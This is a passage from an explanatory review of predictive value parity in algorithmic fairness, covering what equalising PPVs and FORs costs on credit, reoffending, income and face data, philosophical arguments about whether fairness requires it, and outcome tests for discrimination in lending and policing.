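| Optimal rules (Baumann and colleagues) | PPV, FOR or both | Continuous, with people at every score from 0 to 1 | Needed only for full parity |
| Boundary tracing (Benger and Ligett) | PPV and FOR | Discrete, with values that may differ between groups | At the threshold in one group, and usually more widely in the other |

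With continuous scores, a decision-maker can equalise PPVs without randomising, because a small change in the threshold produces a small change in the PPV. With a ten-point scale like that of COMPAS, moving the threshold by one step can change the PPV by several percentage points, so the decision-maker has to choose at random among people with the same score or accept approximate parity. Canetti and colleagues also prove their threshold results for continuous scores, but Benger and Ligett rely on a finite number of score values.

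The methods also need different data. FairBayes-DPP calculates PPVs from recorded outcomes, so a miscalibrated score doesn't necessarily make them wrong, but a lender would need outcomes for applicants it had refused. Boundary tracing needs only the scores and each person's group. Because it assumes the scores are accurate, any error in them carries over to the predictive values.

Benger and Ligett show that if no score is wrong by more than ε in any group, the resulting PPV gap and FOR gap are each at most 2ε. They tested this on two invented groups by adding random errors of up to 0.10 to the scores. The gaps were typically well below 2ε, and accuracy stayed close to the best possible.

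Systematic errors, too, can produce a gap well below the limit. In the earlier variant of the running example, members of group B who score 0.6 have the outcome only 45% of the time, so ε is 0.15 and the limit is 30 percentage points. The rule that was best for accurate scores would give PPVs of 65.5% in group A and 55.9% in group B, a gap of almost 10 points. The FORs would still be equal, because the rule flags everyone whose score is wrong.

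## What equal predictive values cost in tested risk scores

Equalising predictive values can have three drawbacks. Decisions may become less accurate, or less useful to whoever makes them. It may change who gets a loan or who is jailed. And decisions may no longer follow the order of risk scores within each group. Most studies report only accuracy, the share of decisions that turn out to be correct.

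The change tends to look small when measured by accuracy alone. If false positives and false negatives count equally, reversing the decision about a person who scores *s* lowers the chance of a correct decision by |2*s* − 1|, which is two percentage points at a score of 0.51 and 80 points at 0.9. Suppose 10% of a group's members have scores spread evenly between 0.50 and 0.55. Raising the group's threshold from 0.50 to 0.55 reverses the decision for all of them but lowers the group's accuracy by only half a point. If scores are equally dense up to 0.60, raising the threshold to 0.60 affects twice as many people and lowers accuracy by two points, four times as much.

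### Credit scores

In 2026, Benger and Ligett used FICO credit scores to measure what is lost by requiring full predictive value parity. They worked from published totals for white and black borrowers, which give the number of people at each score and the share who defaulted. They started with a lender who approves everyone with at least an even chance of repaying.

Full parity lowers overall accuracy from 88.2% to 86.8%. The table shows the effect on each group. The PPVs and FORs are published values, and the other rows are calculated from these values, the published accuracies and the paper's measure of distance from equalised odds.

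| | White borrowers: one threshold | White borrowers: full parity | Black borrowers: one threshold | Black borrowers: full parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPV | 91% | 91% | 79% | 91% |
| FOR | 20% | 23% | 13% | 23% |
| Approved | 79% | 77% | 32% | 15% |
| Approved, among those who would repay | 94% | 93% | 74% | 41% |
| Correct decisions | 89% | 88% | 84% | 79% |

Approvals of black borrowers fall by half. About two-thirds of the newly refused black applicants would have repaid, while most white applicants with an only slightly better than even chance of repaying still get a loan. Black borrowers make up about an eighth of the data, so overall accuracy falls by only 0.7 points even though accuracy for black borrowers falls by almost six.

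The rest of the loss comes from equalising the FORs. A stricter threshold for black applicants leaves more good borrowers among those refused, which raises their FOR from 13% to 23%. The white group's FOR then has to rise to match, so the lender must turn down some good white applicants as well. A lender who equalised only the PPVs could skip this step and keep accuracy at about 87.5%, which halves the loss. Black applicants would gain almost nothing, because their threshold would barely change.

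Benger and Ligett also looked for the rule that comes closest to equalised odds while keeping full parity. Its accuracy is almost the same, at 86.6%, but it approves only about 11% of black borrowers and 75% of white borrowers.

### Reoffending scores and income predictions

Benger and Ligett had no official totals for COMPAS, so they assigned each of the ten scores the combined reoffending rate of the black and white defendants who received it, and treated that rate as correct for both groups. With these rates, the most accurate single threshold flags scores of 6 and above.

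| | One threshold, white / black | Full parity, both groups |
|---|---|---|
| PPV | 66.1% / 68.1% | 64.5% |
| FOR | 32.7% / 36.2% | 33.5% |
| Overall accuracy | 66.3% | 65.6% |

The gaps in predictive value were already small, and closing them lowers accuracy by 0.7 points. But the new rule lowers the threshold for black defendants from 6 to 5, so it flags about 58% of them instead of 47%, while the share of white defendants it flags falls from 24% to 23%. Among defendants who do not reoffend, the share it flags rises from 31% to 42% for black defendants and stays near 14% for white defendants. Parity therefore widens the difference that ProPublica originally complained about.

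These figures depend on the assumption that a given score corresponds to the same risk in both groups. That is only approximately true of COMPAS, so the rule would leave some gap between the groups' actual predictive values.

The third test is closer to how a developer would work. Benger and Ligett trained a logistic regression model on census data from California to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They calibrated its scores separately for men and women and applied the resulting rule to people outside the training data, repeating the whole procedure 100 times. The average results were:

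| | One threshold, men / women | Full parity, men / women |
|---|---|---|
| PPV | 79.6% / 76.0% | 77.6% / 77.7% |
| FOR | 17.3% / 14.0% | 15.5% / 15.5% |
| Overall accuracy | 81.9% | 81.7% |

In a typical run, the PPVs still differed by about half a percentage point and the FORs by slightly less, because the calibration was not exact. With only a tenth of the calibration data, both gaps usually stayed below one point, and accuracy stayed within a point of the unconstrained model's.

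The selection rates moved further apart here too. The published values imply that, whatever the two base rates are, the fair rule raises the share of men predicted to have a high income by about three percentage points and lowers the share of women by about two and a half.

The measured loss of accuracy may be slightly too low, because the unconstrained model used the raw scores while the fair rule used recalibrated ones. If recalibration made the scores more accurate, that gain would have offset part of the loss caused by parity.

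### Earlier tests of PPV parity alone

Zeng and colleagues tested their threshold algorithm in 2022 and found even smaller losses in accuracy, partly because they did not equalise the FORs. With two groups, their measure of disparity is the gap between the two PPVs.

The simulated data allow an exact calculation because the true probabilities are known. When the groups' base rates were 20% and 40%, the best unconstrained rule left a PPV gap of 5.0 percentage points, and removing that gap lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. When the base rates were 20% and 60%, removing the gap lowered accuracy by 0.3 percentage points.

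They also used CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrity faces. A neural network predicted attributes such as "bangs" from the photographs, and the algorithm equalised PPVs between men and women. The table gives averages over ten runs for the six attributes in the main paper.

| Attribute | Accuracy: unconstrained | Accuracy: PPV parity | PPV gap in points: unconstrained | PPV gap in points: PPV parity |
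|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arched eyebrows | 83.8% | 83.8% | 9.9 | 2.7 |
| Attractive | 82.6% | 82.5% | 16.9 | 7.5 |
| Bags under eyes | 85.2% | 85.3% | 5.6 | 2.4 |
| Bangs | 95.9% | 95.9% | 6.9 | 0.7 |
| Big lips | 71.7% | 70.6% | 11.5 | 2.3 |
| Big nose | 84.7% | 84.5% | 14.5 | 8.3 |

Only "big lips" lost more than 0.2 points. But the algorithm left gaps of about eight points for "attractive" and "big nose", so these rows show the loss from roughly halving a gap, which is smaller than the loss from closing it.

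Zeng and colleagues report in a chart that accuracy was almost unchanged on the Adult income data and COMPAS. They put the probability that chance alone would reduce the PPV gap this much at 0.0004 for Adult and 0.00000003 for COMPAS. These figures are good evidence that the gap narrowed, but they do not measure by how much. The training, validation and test samples together contained one and a half times as many records as the dataset, so many people appeared in more than one sample. That overlap could make the algorithm look better than it would on new people.

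### A cost that accuracy hides

In all of these tests, a false positive counted as much as a false negative. Baumann and colleagues varied the relative weight of the two errors in their 2022 experiment on ProPublica's data. For each of three possible court priorities, they also found the best thresholds under PPV parity and under FOR parity.

| Priority | One threshold | PPV parity, white / non-white | FOR parity, white / non-white |
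|---|---|---|---|
| Both mistakes weighted equally | 0.50 | 0.52 / 0.49 | 0.57 / 0.47 |
| Avoid detaining people who would not reoffend | 0.85 | 0.84 / 0.85 | 0.98 / 0.62 |
| Avoid releasing people who would reoffend | 0.15 | 0.27 / 0.05 | 0.16 / 0.15 |

PPV parity hardly changes the risk thresholds for detention if a court considers releasing a future offender and detaining someone unnecessarily equally bad. The thresholds change much more if the court considers the release ten times as bad. It then detains non-white defendants with a risk of 5% or more, but white defendants only with a risk of 27% or more.

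An ordinary threshold can't push a group's PPV below its base rate, which is 49% for non-white defendants. Even if the court detained all of them, equal PPVs would require white defendants' PPV to rise from 42% to 49%, and the court can raise it only by releasing the white defendants with the lowest scores. The court therefore detains almost every non-white defendant, while the share of white defendants it detains falls from 94% to 71%. These shares are approximate because they come from rounded PPVs and FORs.

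This is a bad result by the court's priorities. The share of white defendants who are released and then reoffend rises from less than 1% to about 5%. The experiment scored a correct decision as +1, an unnecessary detention as −1 and a released reoffender as −10. On that scale, the average score for decisions about white defendants falls from about −0.16 to about −0.3. But the share of those decisions that are correct rises from about 45% to 59%, because most of the people newly released would not have reoffended. For non-white defendants, the share of correct decisions falls by only about two percentage points. Someone who judged the constraint by accuracy would probably conclude that it had improved the court's decisions.

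FOR parity has a similar effect on a court with the opposite priority, avoiding unnecessary detention. Such a court ordinarily detains fewer than one in ten defendants in either group. To equalise the FORs, it would release nearly all white defendants and detain about a quarter of non-white defendants. The share of detained non-white defendants who would not have reoffended would rise from 8% to 24%.

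To two decimal places, four of the six constrained rules lower the threshold for non-white defendants, and none raises it. Baumann and colleagues found this counter-intuitive, since people expect a fairness constraint to help the disadvantaged group. The constraint also made decisions harsher for black borrowers in the FICO test, although there it raised their threshold. Black borrowers had a lower base rate of repayment and therefore a lower PPV, which the lender raised by approving fewer of them. The court detained more non-white defendants to lower their PPV, which was higher because they had a higher base rate of reoffending.

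As in the running example, the decision-maker could instead close the gap in predictive values by approving more white applicants or detaining fewer white defendants. Black borrowers and non-white defendants would be no worse off, but the difference in selection rates would still grow.

### Decisions by lottery

The constrained rules in the CelebA and court tests are thresholds, so they preserve the ranking within each group. Full parity usually breaks that ranking in one group, and the published figures roughly indicate how many people this affects.

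In the FICO test, the rule for black borrowers is a threshold, but no threshold gives white borrowers the required PPV and FOR. One solution is to send about 3% of white applicants to a lottery that ignores their scores and approves 77% of them, the group's overall rate. In the COMPAS test, the lottery would include about 7% of white defendants and flag 23% of them.

In 2025, Jiang and Dobriban counted how many decisions changed when rules had to limit gaps in PPVs, selection rates and error rates at once. Their method starts from the thresholds that come closest to the target rates, then randomly reverses as few decisions as possible. It reversed about 6% of decisions on COMPAS, 3% on American census income data with five groups, and 2% on the income data with two groups.

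These shares are small, but the lottery may be harder to defend than the loss of accuracy. A defendant with a score of 1 could go to jail because of a random draw, while one with a score of 10 goes home. Jiang and Dobriban suggest that later methods might limit the randomness to part of the population.

### Comparison with other constraints

The running example allows a direct comparison, because each rule in the table is the most accurate one that satisfies its constraint.

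| Constraint | Correct decisions | Flagged, group A / group B |
|---|---|---|
| None (one threshold of 0.5) | 71.0% | 70% / 30% |
| PPV parity | 69.75% | 70% / 17.5%, or 82.5% / 30% |
| FOR parity | 69.4% | 86% / 30% |
| Full predictive value parity | 69.2% | 86% / 31% |
| Equal opportunity | 68.0% | 60% / 50% |
| Demographic parity | 67.0% | 50% / 50% |
| Equalised odds | 66.9% | 40% / 33% |

Predictive value parity reduces accuracy the least here, but it widens the difference in selection rates from 40 points to more than 50. The other three constraints reduce accuracy two to three times as much and shrink that difference to 10 points or less. PPV parity loses less accuracy partly because there is less to correct, since the single threshold leaves PPVs only 4.8 points apart, compared with 30 points for the true positive rates and 40 for the selection rates.

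That order would reverse for a score with a large PPV gap and similar selection rates, like the one for groups C and D. Those groups already satisfy demographic parity at a threshold of 0.5, so only PPV parity would require a change.

No test on real data provides an equally clean comparison. Jiang and Dobriban come closest, but they tested PPV parity only in combination with demographic parity and equalised odds, allowing gaps of up to five points on each measure. They compared this with an existing method that aims at demographic parity or equalised odds alone.

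| Data | No constraint | Demographic parity | Equalised odds | Both, plus PPV parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, two groups | 68% | 67% | 67% | 61% |
| Census income, two groups | 79% | 78% | 78% | 75% |
| Census income, five groups | 79% | 78% | 78% | 69% |

Equalising selection rates or error rates lowered accuracy by about one point each time. Full parity lowered it by more than that on FICO scores and by less on California incomes. The comparison makes equalised odds look slightly better than it is, because on COMPAS the rule still left true positive rates nine points apart.

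The last column is of little use for measuring the loss from PPV parity alone, because it combines conditions that conflict whenever base rates differ. Even a rule that Jiang and Dobriban fitted to the test data did almost no better, at 62%, 75% and 69%, so the loss comes mostly from the constraints rather than from a weakness in the method.

A second experiment dropped demographic parity and equal false positive rates, and required equal opportunity, PPV parity and FOR parity to hold within ten points. On COMPAS, accuracy fell from 68% to 65%. On the income data with two groups, the best possible rule lost almost no accuracy, because the unconstrained gaps were already within the limit or close to it. With five groups, accuracy fell from 78% to 57%. The rule approximately met its limits, but only by leaving the groups' selection rates 48 points apart and their false positive rates 57 points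 apart. In two-thirds of the runs, no rule met all three limits on the data used to choose it, so the software relaxed them slightly.

The evidence on error rates is much broader. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) covers 11 prediction tasks on six datasets and more than 11,000 trained models. In every case, adjusting the decisions of the most accurate model gave the best available compromise between accuracy and equal error rates. None of the works discussed here offers a comparable study of predictive values. The largest benchmark whose aims include "predictive parity", by Hsu and colleagues, measures calibration error, so it does not show what would be lost by equalizing PPVs.

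The loss a fairness constraint adds also depends on how strictly the decision-maker applies it. *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) works through an example of equalised odds in which the outcome is what would happen if nobody intervened. The unconstrained score's error rates differed between groups by 24 and 40 points. Eliminating both differences raised the average loss by 0.10, the largest increase of any setting, and looser limits raised it less. The same should hold for predictive values, because reclassifying the people nearest the threshold adds the least loss. A lender who accepted a PPV gap of a few points would be able to approve some of the black applicants whom exact parity turns away, starting with those most likely to repay.

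### Where measurements are missing

All four papers that measure the cost of equal predictive values use COMPAS data, and three of them also use income data from American surveys or censuses. The only other real data are FICO scores and CelebA. None of the papers tests a clinical risk score, although hospitals use such scores to make many yes-or-no decisions.

Several of the predicted outcomes, such as earning more than $50,000 or having a big nose, have little to do with any real decision, so the weight given to each mistake in these tests is a convention. This matters even for the FICO result, which assumes that a lender would approve anyone with at least an even chance of repaying. A lender that loses more on a default than it earns on a good loan would set a higher threshold. At 0.8, for example, both groups' PPVs would already be between 80% and 100%, so PPV parity might require a smaller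 change. The same published totals would make it straightforward to repeat the test with a realistic threshold and report the lender's profit along with approvals in each group.

Most of the tests also compare only two groups. The main evidence on more than two groups is the drop to 57% accuracy with five, which comes from a single dataset and a combination of three constraints. Grazioso and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that they knew of no earlier work on sufficiency for decisions with more than two possible results.

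Finally, every figure comes from applying a new rule to old records. No lender or court in these studies changed its decisions, so nobody has observed how applicants, judges or loan officers would respond. A judge who knew that a tool flagged black defendants at a score of 5 and white defendants at 6 might give the flag less weight for one group, and the predictive values of the judge's decisions could then differ between groups again.

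## Whether fairness requires equal predictive values

Northpointe defended COMPAS with figures, but also on the moral principle that a label is fair if it means the same thing for every group. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) applies this principle to any positive prediction, which "should carry the same meaning regardless of group membership". Philosophers have mostly debated the related claim about calibrated scores, but many of their arguments also apply to PPV parity.

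### The argument and its premises

The argument for PPV parity has three premises:

1. A flag is a claim about the person who receives it.
2. That claim should be equally reliable whichever group the person belongs to.
3. If the PPVs differ, the claim is less reliable for one group than for another.

It follows that a rule with unequal PPVs is unfair. A parallel argument about people who are not flagged leads to FOR parity.

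Some flags may be decisions rather than claims about a person. A judge who reads "high risk" in a report learns something about the defendant, but a bank that approves a loan has decided only that the loan is worth the risk, not that the borrower will repay. A clinic might call back everyone with at least a 5% chance of cancer, although most of them are healthy. If these decisions imply anything about a person, it is that the person's chance of the outcome is at or above the threshold. With a calibrated score and one threshold, that is equally true in every group.

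However, other people draw conclusions from decisions without seeing the scores. Colleagues know whom a firm hired, but not how each applicant scored. Patty and Penn (2023), in *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, base a case for parity on these later consequences. In their model, the value of a decision to the person who receives it is

P(*Y* = 1 | decision, group) × *w*,

where *w* is how much the person gains from being thought to have the outcome, such as being competent. They call a rule prejudice-free if nobody who knows their decision would do better as a member of the other group. For yes-or-no decisions, they prove that this is equivalent to full predictive value parity if and only if *w* is the same in every group. If a reputation for competence is worth more to women than to men, equal predictive values still leave them with unequal payoffs.

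Patty and Penn define a similar condition that applies before the decision, while people are choosing how to behave. A rule is envy-free if nobody at that point would prefer to be in the other group. When preferences don't depend on group, this is equivalent to equalised odds. The conflict between predictive values and error rates is therefore also a conflict between two things that people affected by a rule could reasonably want.

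Equal reliability is hard to define because everyone belongs to many groups. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu, 2024) gives an example of eight equally large groups whose members all have a risk score of 8, but whose chances of the outcome range from 60% to 100%. The example concerns calibration, but it also applies to PPVs if a rule flags exactly these people.

| Flagged people | PPV |
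|---|---|
| Black / white | 80% / 80% |
| Aged 35 / aged 20 | 80% / 80% |
| Men / women | 92.5% / 67.5% |
| White women aged 20 | 70% |

A rule flags Emily, who is white, female and 20. The rule's PPV is 80% for white people and for people her age, 67.5% for women, and 70% for people who share all three traits. Philosophers call the question of which figure applies to her the reference class problem. Requiring parity for every possible group does not solve it, because the people a rule wrongly flags are also a group, and their PPV is zero.

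One response is to require parity only between groups that matter socially or historically. Hu discusses the philosopher Benjamin Eva's version of this view. In Eva's example, an insurer gives some old and young drivers the same score although the old drivers are safer. Among drivers who share a higher score, the young ones are safer. The errors cancel out across the age groups, so Eva considers the insurer fair. Hu replies that this is little comfort to the old drivers whose risk the insurer overstates. An auditor may still have good reason to compare races, but the result is an average, so Emily cannot learn from it how reliable her own flag is.

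### Hedden's coins

The third premise treats the PPV as a measure of reliability. In the running example, the PPVs differed even though every score was exactly right. Hedden (2021) uses a similar case in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* to argue against almost every statistical criterion of fairness.

Each person receives a random coin, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and goes at random into room A or room B. A predictor uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. The table shows the results if the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

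| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (heads) | 50% | 50% |
| Selection rate (predicted heads) | 60% | 50% |
| PPV | 75% | 60% |
| FOR | 12.5% | 40% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Wrong predictions | 20% | 40% |
| Average score of people whose coins land heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people whose coins land tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

This predictor fails all of the eleven criteria Hedden lists except calibration within groups, even though the base rates are equal. Yet it seems perfectly fair. It uses only the label, which has nothing to do with the room a person is in, and no other method could be expected to predict as well. If a fair predictor can fail a criterion, that criterion is not necessary for fairness.

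Enforcing PPV parity here would produce absurd predictions. Nobody in room B has more than a 60% chance of heads, so room A's PPV would have to fall to 60% or less. If the predictor kept all its existing predictions of heads, it would also have to predict heads for about four people in room A whose coins have only a one-in-eight chance of landing heads.

Hedden considers the objection that predictions about coins are too trivial to be unfair. He replies that even if people won or lost something depending on the prediction made about them, the predictor would not treat anyone worse because of their room. The argument also works without coins, since a predictor could know each person's exact chance of defaulting on a loan and still fail the same criteria after people were randomly divided into rooms.

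A random division would almost never put all the 0.75 and 0.125 coins in the same room, but a single case, however unlikely, can show that a criterion is unnecessary for fairness. Hedden accepts that unequal PPVs may be evidence of unfairness, for example if they suggest that a predictor relies on group membership. He also limits his conclusion to predictions, and thinks that using different thresholds for different groups can sometimes be a reasonable response to injustice elsewhere.

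### Whether people are like coins

In *People are not coins*, Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) accept Hedden's argument as applied to coins but not to most risk scores. Anyone can measure a coin's chance of landing heads by tossing it many times, but a court cannot repeatedly release the same defendant to measure their risk. The developers of COMPAS therefore had to estimate each defendant's risk from other people's records.

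Viganò and colleagues see a moral difference between basing a driver's premium on her own accident record, which judges her by what she did, and basing it on the records of people of her age and gender, which charges her partly for what they did. In their view, using group records fails to treat her as an individual and so needs a justification. It might be justified only if the harm from mistakes is proportionate across groups, which a statistical criterion could help to ensure.

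Critics of this view argue that judging someone on individual evidence also requires generalisations. Viganò and colleagues reply that these generalisations can be about the same person over time.

Their reply shows that Hedden has not ruled out the other criteria for real risk scores, but it gives little support to PPV parity. Their example criterion, equalised odds, generally conflicts with PPV parity when base rates differ. In *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, two of the same researchers, Loi and Heitz (2022), argue that violating calibration between groups is unfair in some cases and not in others, so examples of either kind do not generalise.

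### A hiring committee

Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, goes further than Hedden by arguing that fairness does not require calibration either. For a yes-or-no decision, he uses "calibration" to mean equal PPVs. In his example, 500 men and 500 women apply for a job. Past discrimination has kept women from gaining experience, so only 20 of the women are qualified, compared with 180 of the men. A hiring committee correctly judges 90% of qualified applicants and 90% of unqualified ones, among both men and women.

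| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, judged qualified | 162 | 18 |
| Unqualified, judged qualified | 32 | 48 |
| Qualified, judged unqualified | 18 | 2 |
| Unqualified, judged unqualified | 288 | 432 |
| PPV | 84% | 27% |
| FOR | 6% | 0.5% |

Researchers often test for bias in hiring by sending employers identical applications under male and female names. Such a test would find no bias here, although the PPVs are 56 points apart. Lippert-Rasmussen points out that three plausible claims cannot all be true:

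- Unequal PPVs do not make hiring unfairly biased.
- Hiring and sentencing do not differ in this respect.
- Unequal PPVs do make sentencing unfairly biased, as Northpointe's principle implies.

He rejects the claim about sentencing. To defend the claim about hiring, he imagines that the committee gives every man five extra points. Men judged qualified might still be more likely to be qualified than women judged qualified. If unequal PPVs were unfair, men could complain that a procedure that favours them is biased against them.

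He also looks for a difference between hiring and sentencing that would justify different standards. He considers the use of software, the fact that punishment harms people while a job benefits them, the use of statistics about other people, and the role of the state. None of these convinces him. For example, if a computer reached the same verdicts as the committee, no applicant would have a new complaint. He acknowledges that there could still be some other relevant difference.

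Lippert-Rasmussen suggests a weaker principle for sentencing, that unequal PPVs are unfair unless they reflect different base rates. Hedden's coin example counts against even this principle, because the predictor seems fair even though the rooms have equal base rates and unequal PPVs.

The PPV gaps in the two examples have different causes. Hedden's predictor knows everyone's exact chance, while the committee ignores applicants' sex, even though sex predicts experience in this example. An employer who knew the figures and wanted to hire only people who were more likely than not to be qualified would hire only men. Anyone who finds that unfair must accept that using the most accurate probabilities can be unfair.

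But the women the committee approves may also have a complaint about the original procedure. Colleagues who know the figures will consider a man hired through it three times as likely to be qualified as a woman. Patty and Penn's argument is about this kind of later disadvantage.

### Unequal success rates as evidence of discrimination

Economists also use PPVs as evidence of a double standard. In the outcome test, which Gary Becker proposed, a researcher compares success rates among the people selected from each group. If minority borrowers repay more often than white borrowers, the bank may be lending only to exceptionally well-qualified minority applicants. In policing, the success rate is the hit rate, the share of searches that find contraband. A lower hit rate for one group suggests that officers search its members on weaker evidence.

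The outcome test can mislead when groups have different score distributions. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, imagine white drivers who have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and black drivers who have either a 1% or a 50% chance. If officers search everyone with at least a 10% chance, the hit rates will be 75% and 50%. The test then indicates discrimination against black drivers, although the officers applied the same threshold to everyone.

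The same data can result from opposite kinds of discrimination. In another example, officers search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, with hit rates of 39% and 44%. Thresholds of 30% for red drivers and 35% for blue drivers, which discriminate against red drivers, could produce these figures. If the blue drivers' chances were more spread out, thresholds of 30% for red drivers and 25% for blue drivers could also produce them, and officers would be discriminating against blue drivers.

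Simoiu and colleagues developed the threshold test to estimate the standards directly. It assumes that each stopped driver's chance of carrying contraband comes from a beta distribution, and that officers search when the chance reaches a threshold that may vary by race and police department. Search rates and hit rates do not determine both the distributions and the thresholds, so the model also assumes that each distribution depends on separate effects for race and department. This lets it combine evidence from many departments.

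They applied the test to 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina from 2009 to 2014.

| Drivers | Searched | Hit rate | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

In Raleigh, the hit rate was 16% for black drivers and 13% for white drivers, so the outcome test suggests discrimination against white drivers. The threshold test suggests discrimination against black drivers, because the estimated search threshold is 6% for black drivers and 9% for white drivers.

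Gaebler and Goel caution that these estimates depend on the assumed shape of the distributions. Their own test needs only search rates and hit rates. It indicates discrimination against a group only if officers search its members more often and find contraband on them less often. They prove that this conclusion is correct when people's true risks satisfy the monotone likelihood ratio property, the condition in Camp's theorem. Under that condition, at least one of the two comparisons must correctly indicate which group faces discrimination, so if they agree, both are correct.

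The data covered 2.8 million stops by 56 Californian law enforcement agencies in 2022. The test indicated discrimination against black people in 33 agencies and against Hispanic people in 32, and was inconclusive in nearly all the others. By contrast, the ordinary outcome test suggested that about a third of the agencies searched white people on weaker evidence than black people.

The combined test can still be wrong. In the example of red and blue drivers, it indicates discrimination against red drivers under both pairs of thresholds, because both pairs produce the same search rates and hit rates. It also does not measure the size of a double standard.

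Despite its weaknesses, the outcome test can be more informative than a comparison of error rates. Camp describes a bank that holds black borrowers to a much higher standard, so that those who get loans repay more often than white borrowers do. The outcome test would detect the higher standard, but a researcher who compared a repayment model's false negative rates might conclude that the model or the bank was unfair to white borrowers.

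Outcome tests treat unequal PPVs as a sign of unequal thresholds, which they regard as the actual wrong. A bank or police force that sets different thresholds for different groups to equalise PPVs could therefore pass the test by introducing the double standard it is meant to detect.

### When the recorded outcome is misleading

Equal predictive values can also hide a difference between groups if the recorded outcome is a poor measure of what matters. Lippert-Rasmussen points out that official records list who was charged or convicted, not who reoffended. Suppose 60% of flagged people in each of two groups are re-arrested, but police catch 90% of reoffenders in one group and 75% in the other. If police arrest nobody by mistake, 67% of flagged people in the more heavily policed group reoffended, and 80% in the other.

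Even a small difference in policing could change the comparison for COMPAS. If police were about 6% more likely to arrest a black reoffender than a white one, the PPVs in ProPublica's original counts, 63% for black defendants and 59% for white defendants, would correspond to equal rates of reoffending. If the difference in arrests were larger, flagged white defendants would have the higher rate of reoffending.

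*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar problem in a commercial algorithm that health systems used to choose patients for a programme of extra care. The algorithm predicted each patient's future medical costs, and black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. But the black patients were sicker. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

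Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally sick white patients, and costs understated their needs. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that correcting this disparity would raise the share of black patients among those who automatically qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%. An audit of whether the algorithm predicted costs equally well for both groups would not have revealed the problem. The solution was to predict a better measure of health rather than adjust the thresholds.

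Contraband is a more reliable outcome in this respect, because a search either finds it or doesn't. Gaebler and Goel think the California agencies probably recorded these finds accurately, but warn that agencies elsewhere may not have.

### When users have reason to care about PPV

Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that an algorithm's statistical properties have at best an unclear relationship with what happens to people, and that assessing its harms requires looking at the organisation that uses it. Whether PPV matters likewise depends on what users do with a flag.

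A clinic with few follow-up places wants a high PPV so that those places go to patients who need them. *FairBED* (2026) notes that equal PPVs are a growing priority in healthcare, but a clinic can want a high PPV without wanting equal PPVs. Suppose groups A and B in the running example have 100 members each, and the clinic has 100 places. With a single threshold of 0.5, it gives 70 places to group A and 30 to group B, and 70 of the 100 patients it sees have the outcome.

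The best way to equalise the PPVs without changing the number of places is to move about seven places from group B patients with a 60% chance of the outcome to group A patients with a 40% chance. The clinic would then find about 69 patients with the outcome instead of 70. Group B, which already had fewer places, would lose nearly a quarter of them.

In policing, a low hit rate means that officers search many innocent people for each discovery. But the hit rate does not reflect how often they search. In the North Carolina data, officers found nothing in 71% of searches of black drivers and 68% of searches of white drivers. Because they searched black drivers more often, they searched and found nothing on 3.8% of the black drivers they stopped, compared with 2.1% of the white drivers. Equalizing hit rates, as PPV parity requires, would not necessarily reduce that difference.

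Equal PPVs are most useful to someone who sees only the flag, such as a judge. If the PPVs differ, such a judge has a reason to consider a defendant's group. PPV parity would remove that reason, but so would showing the judge the calibrated scores, which wouldn't change who is flagged.
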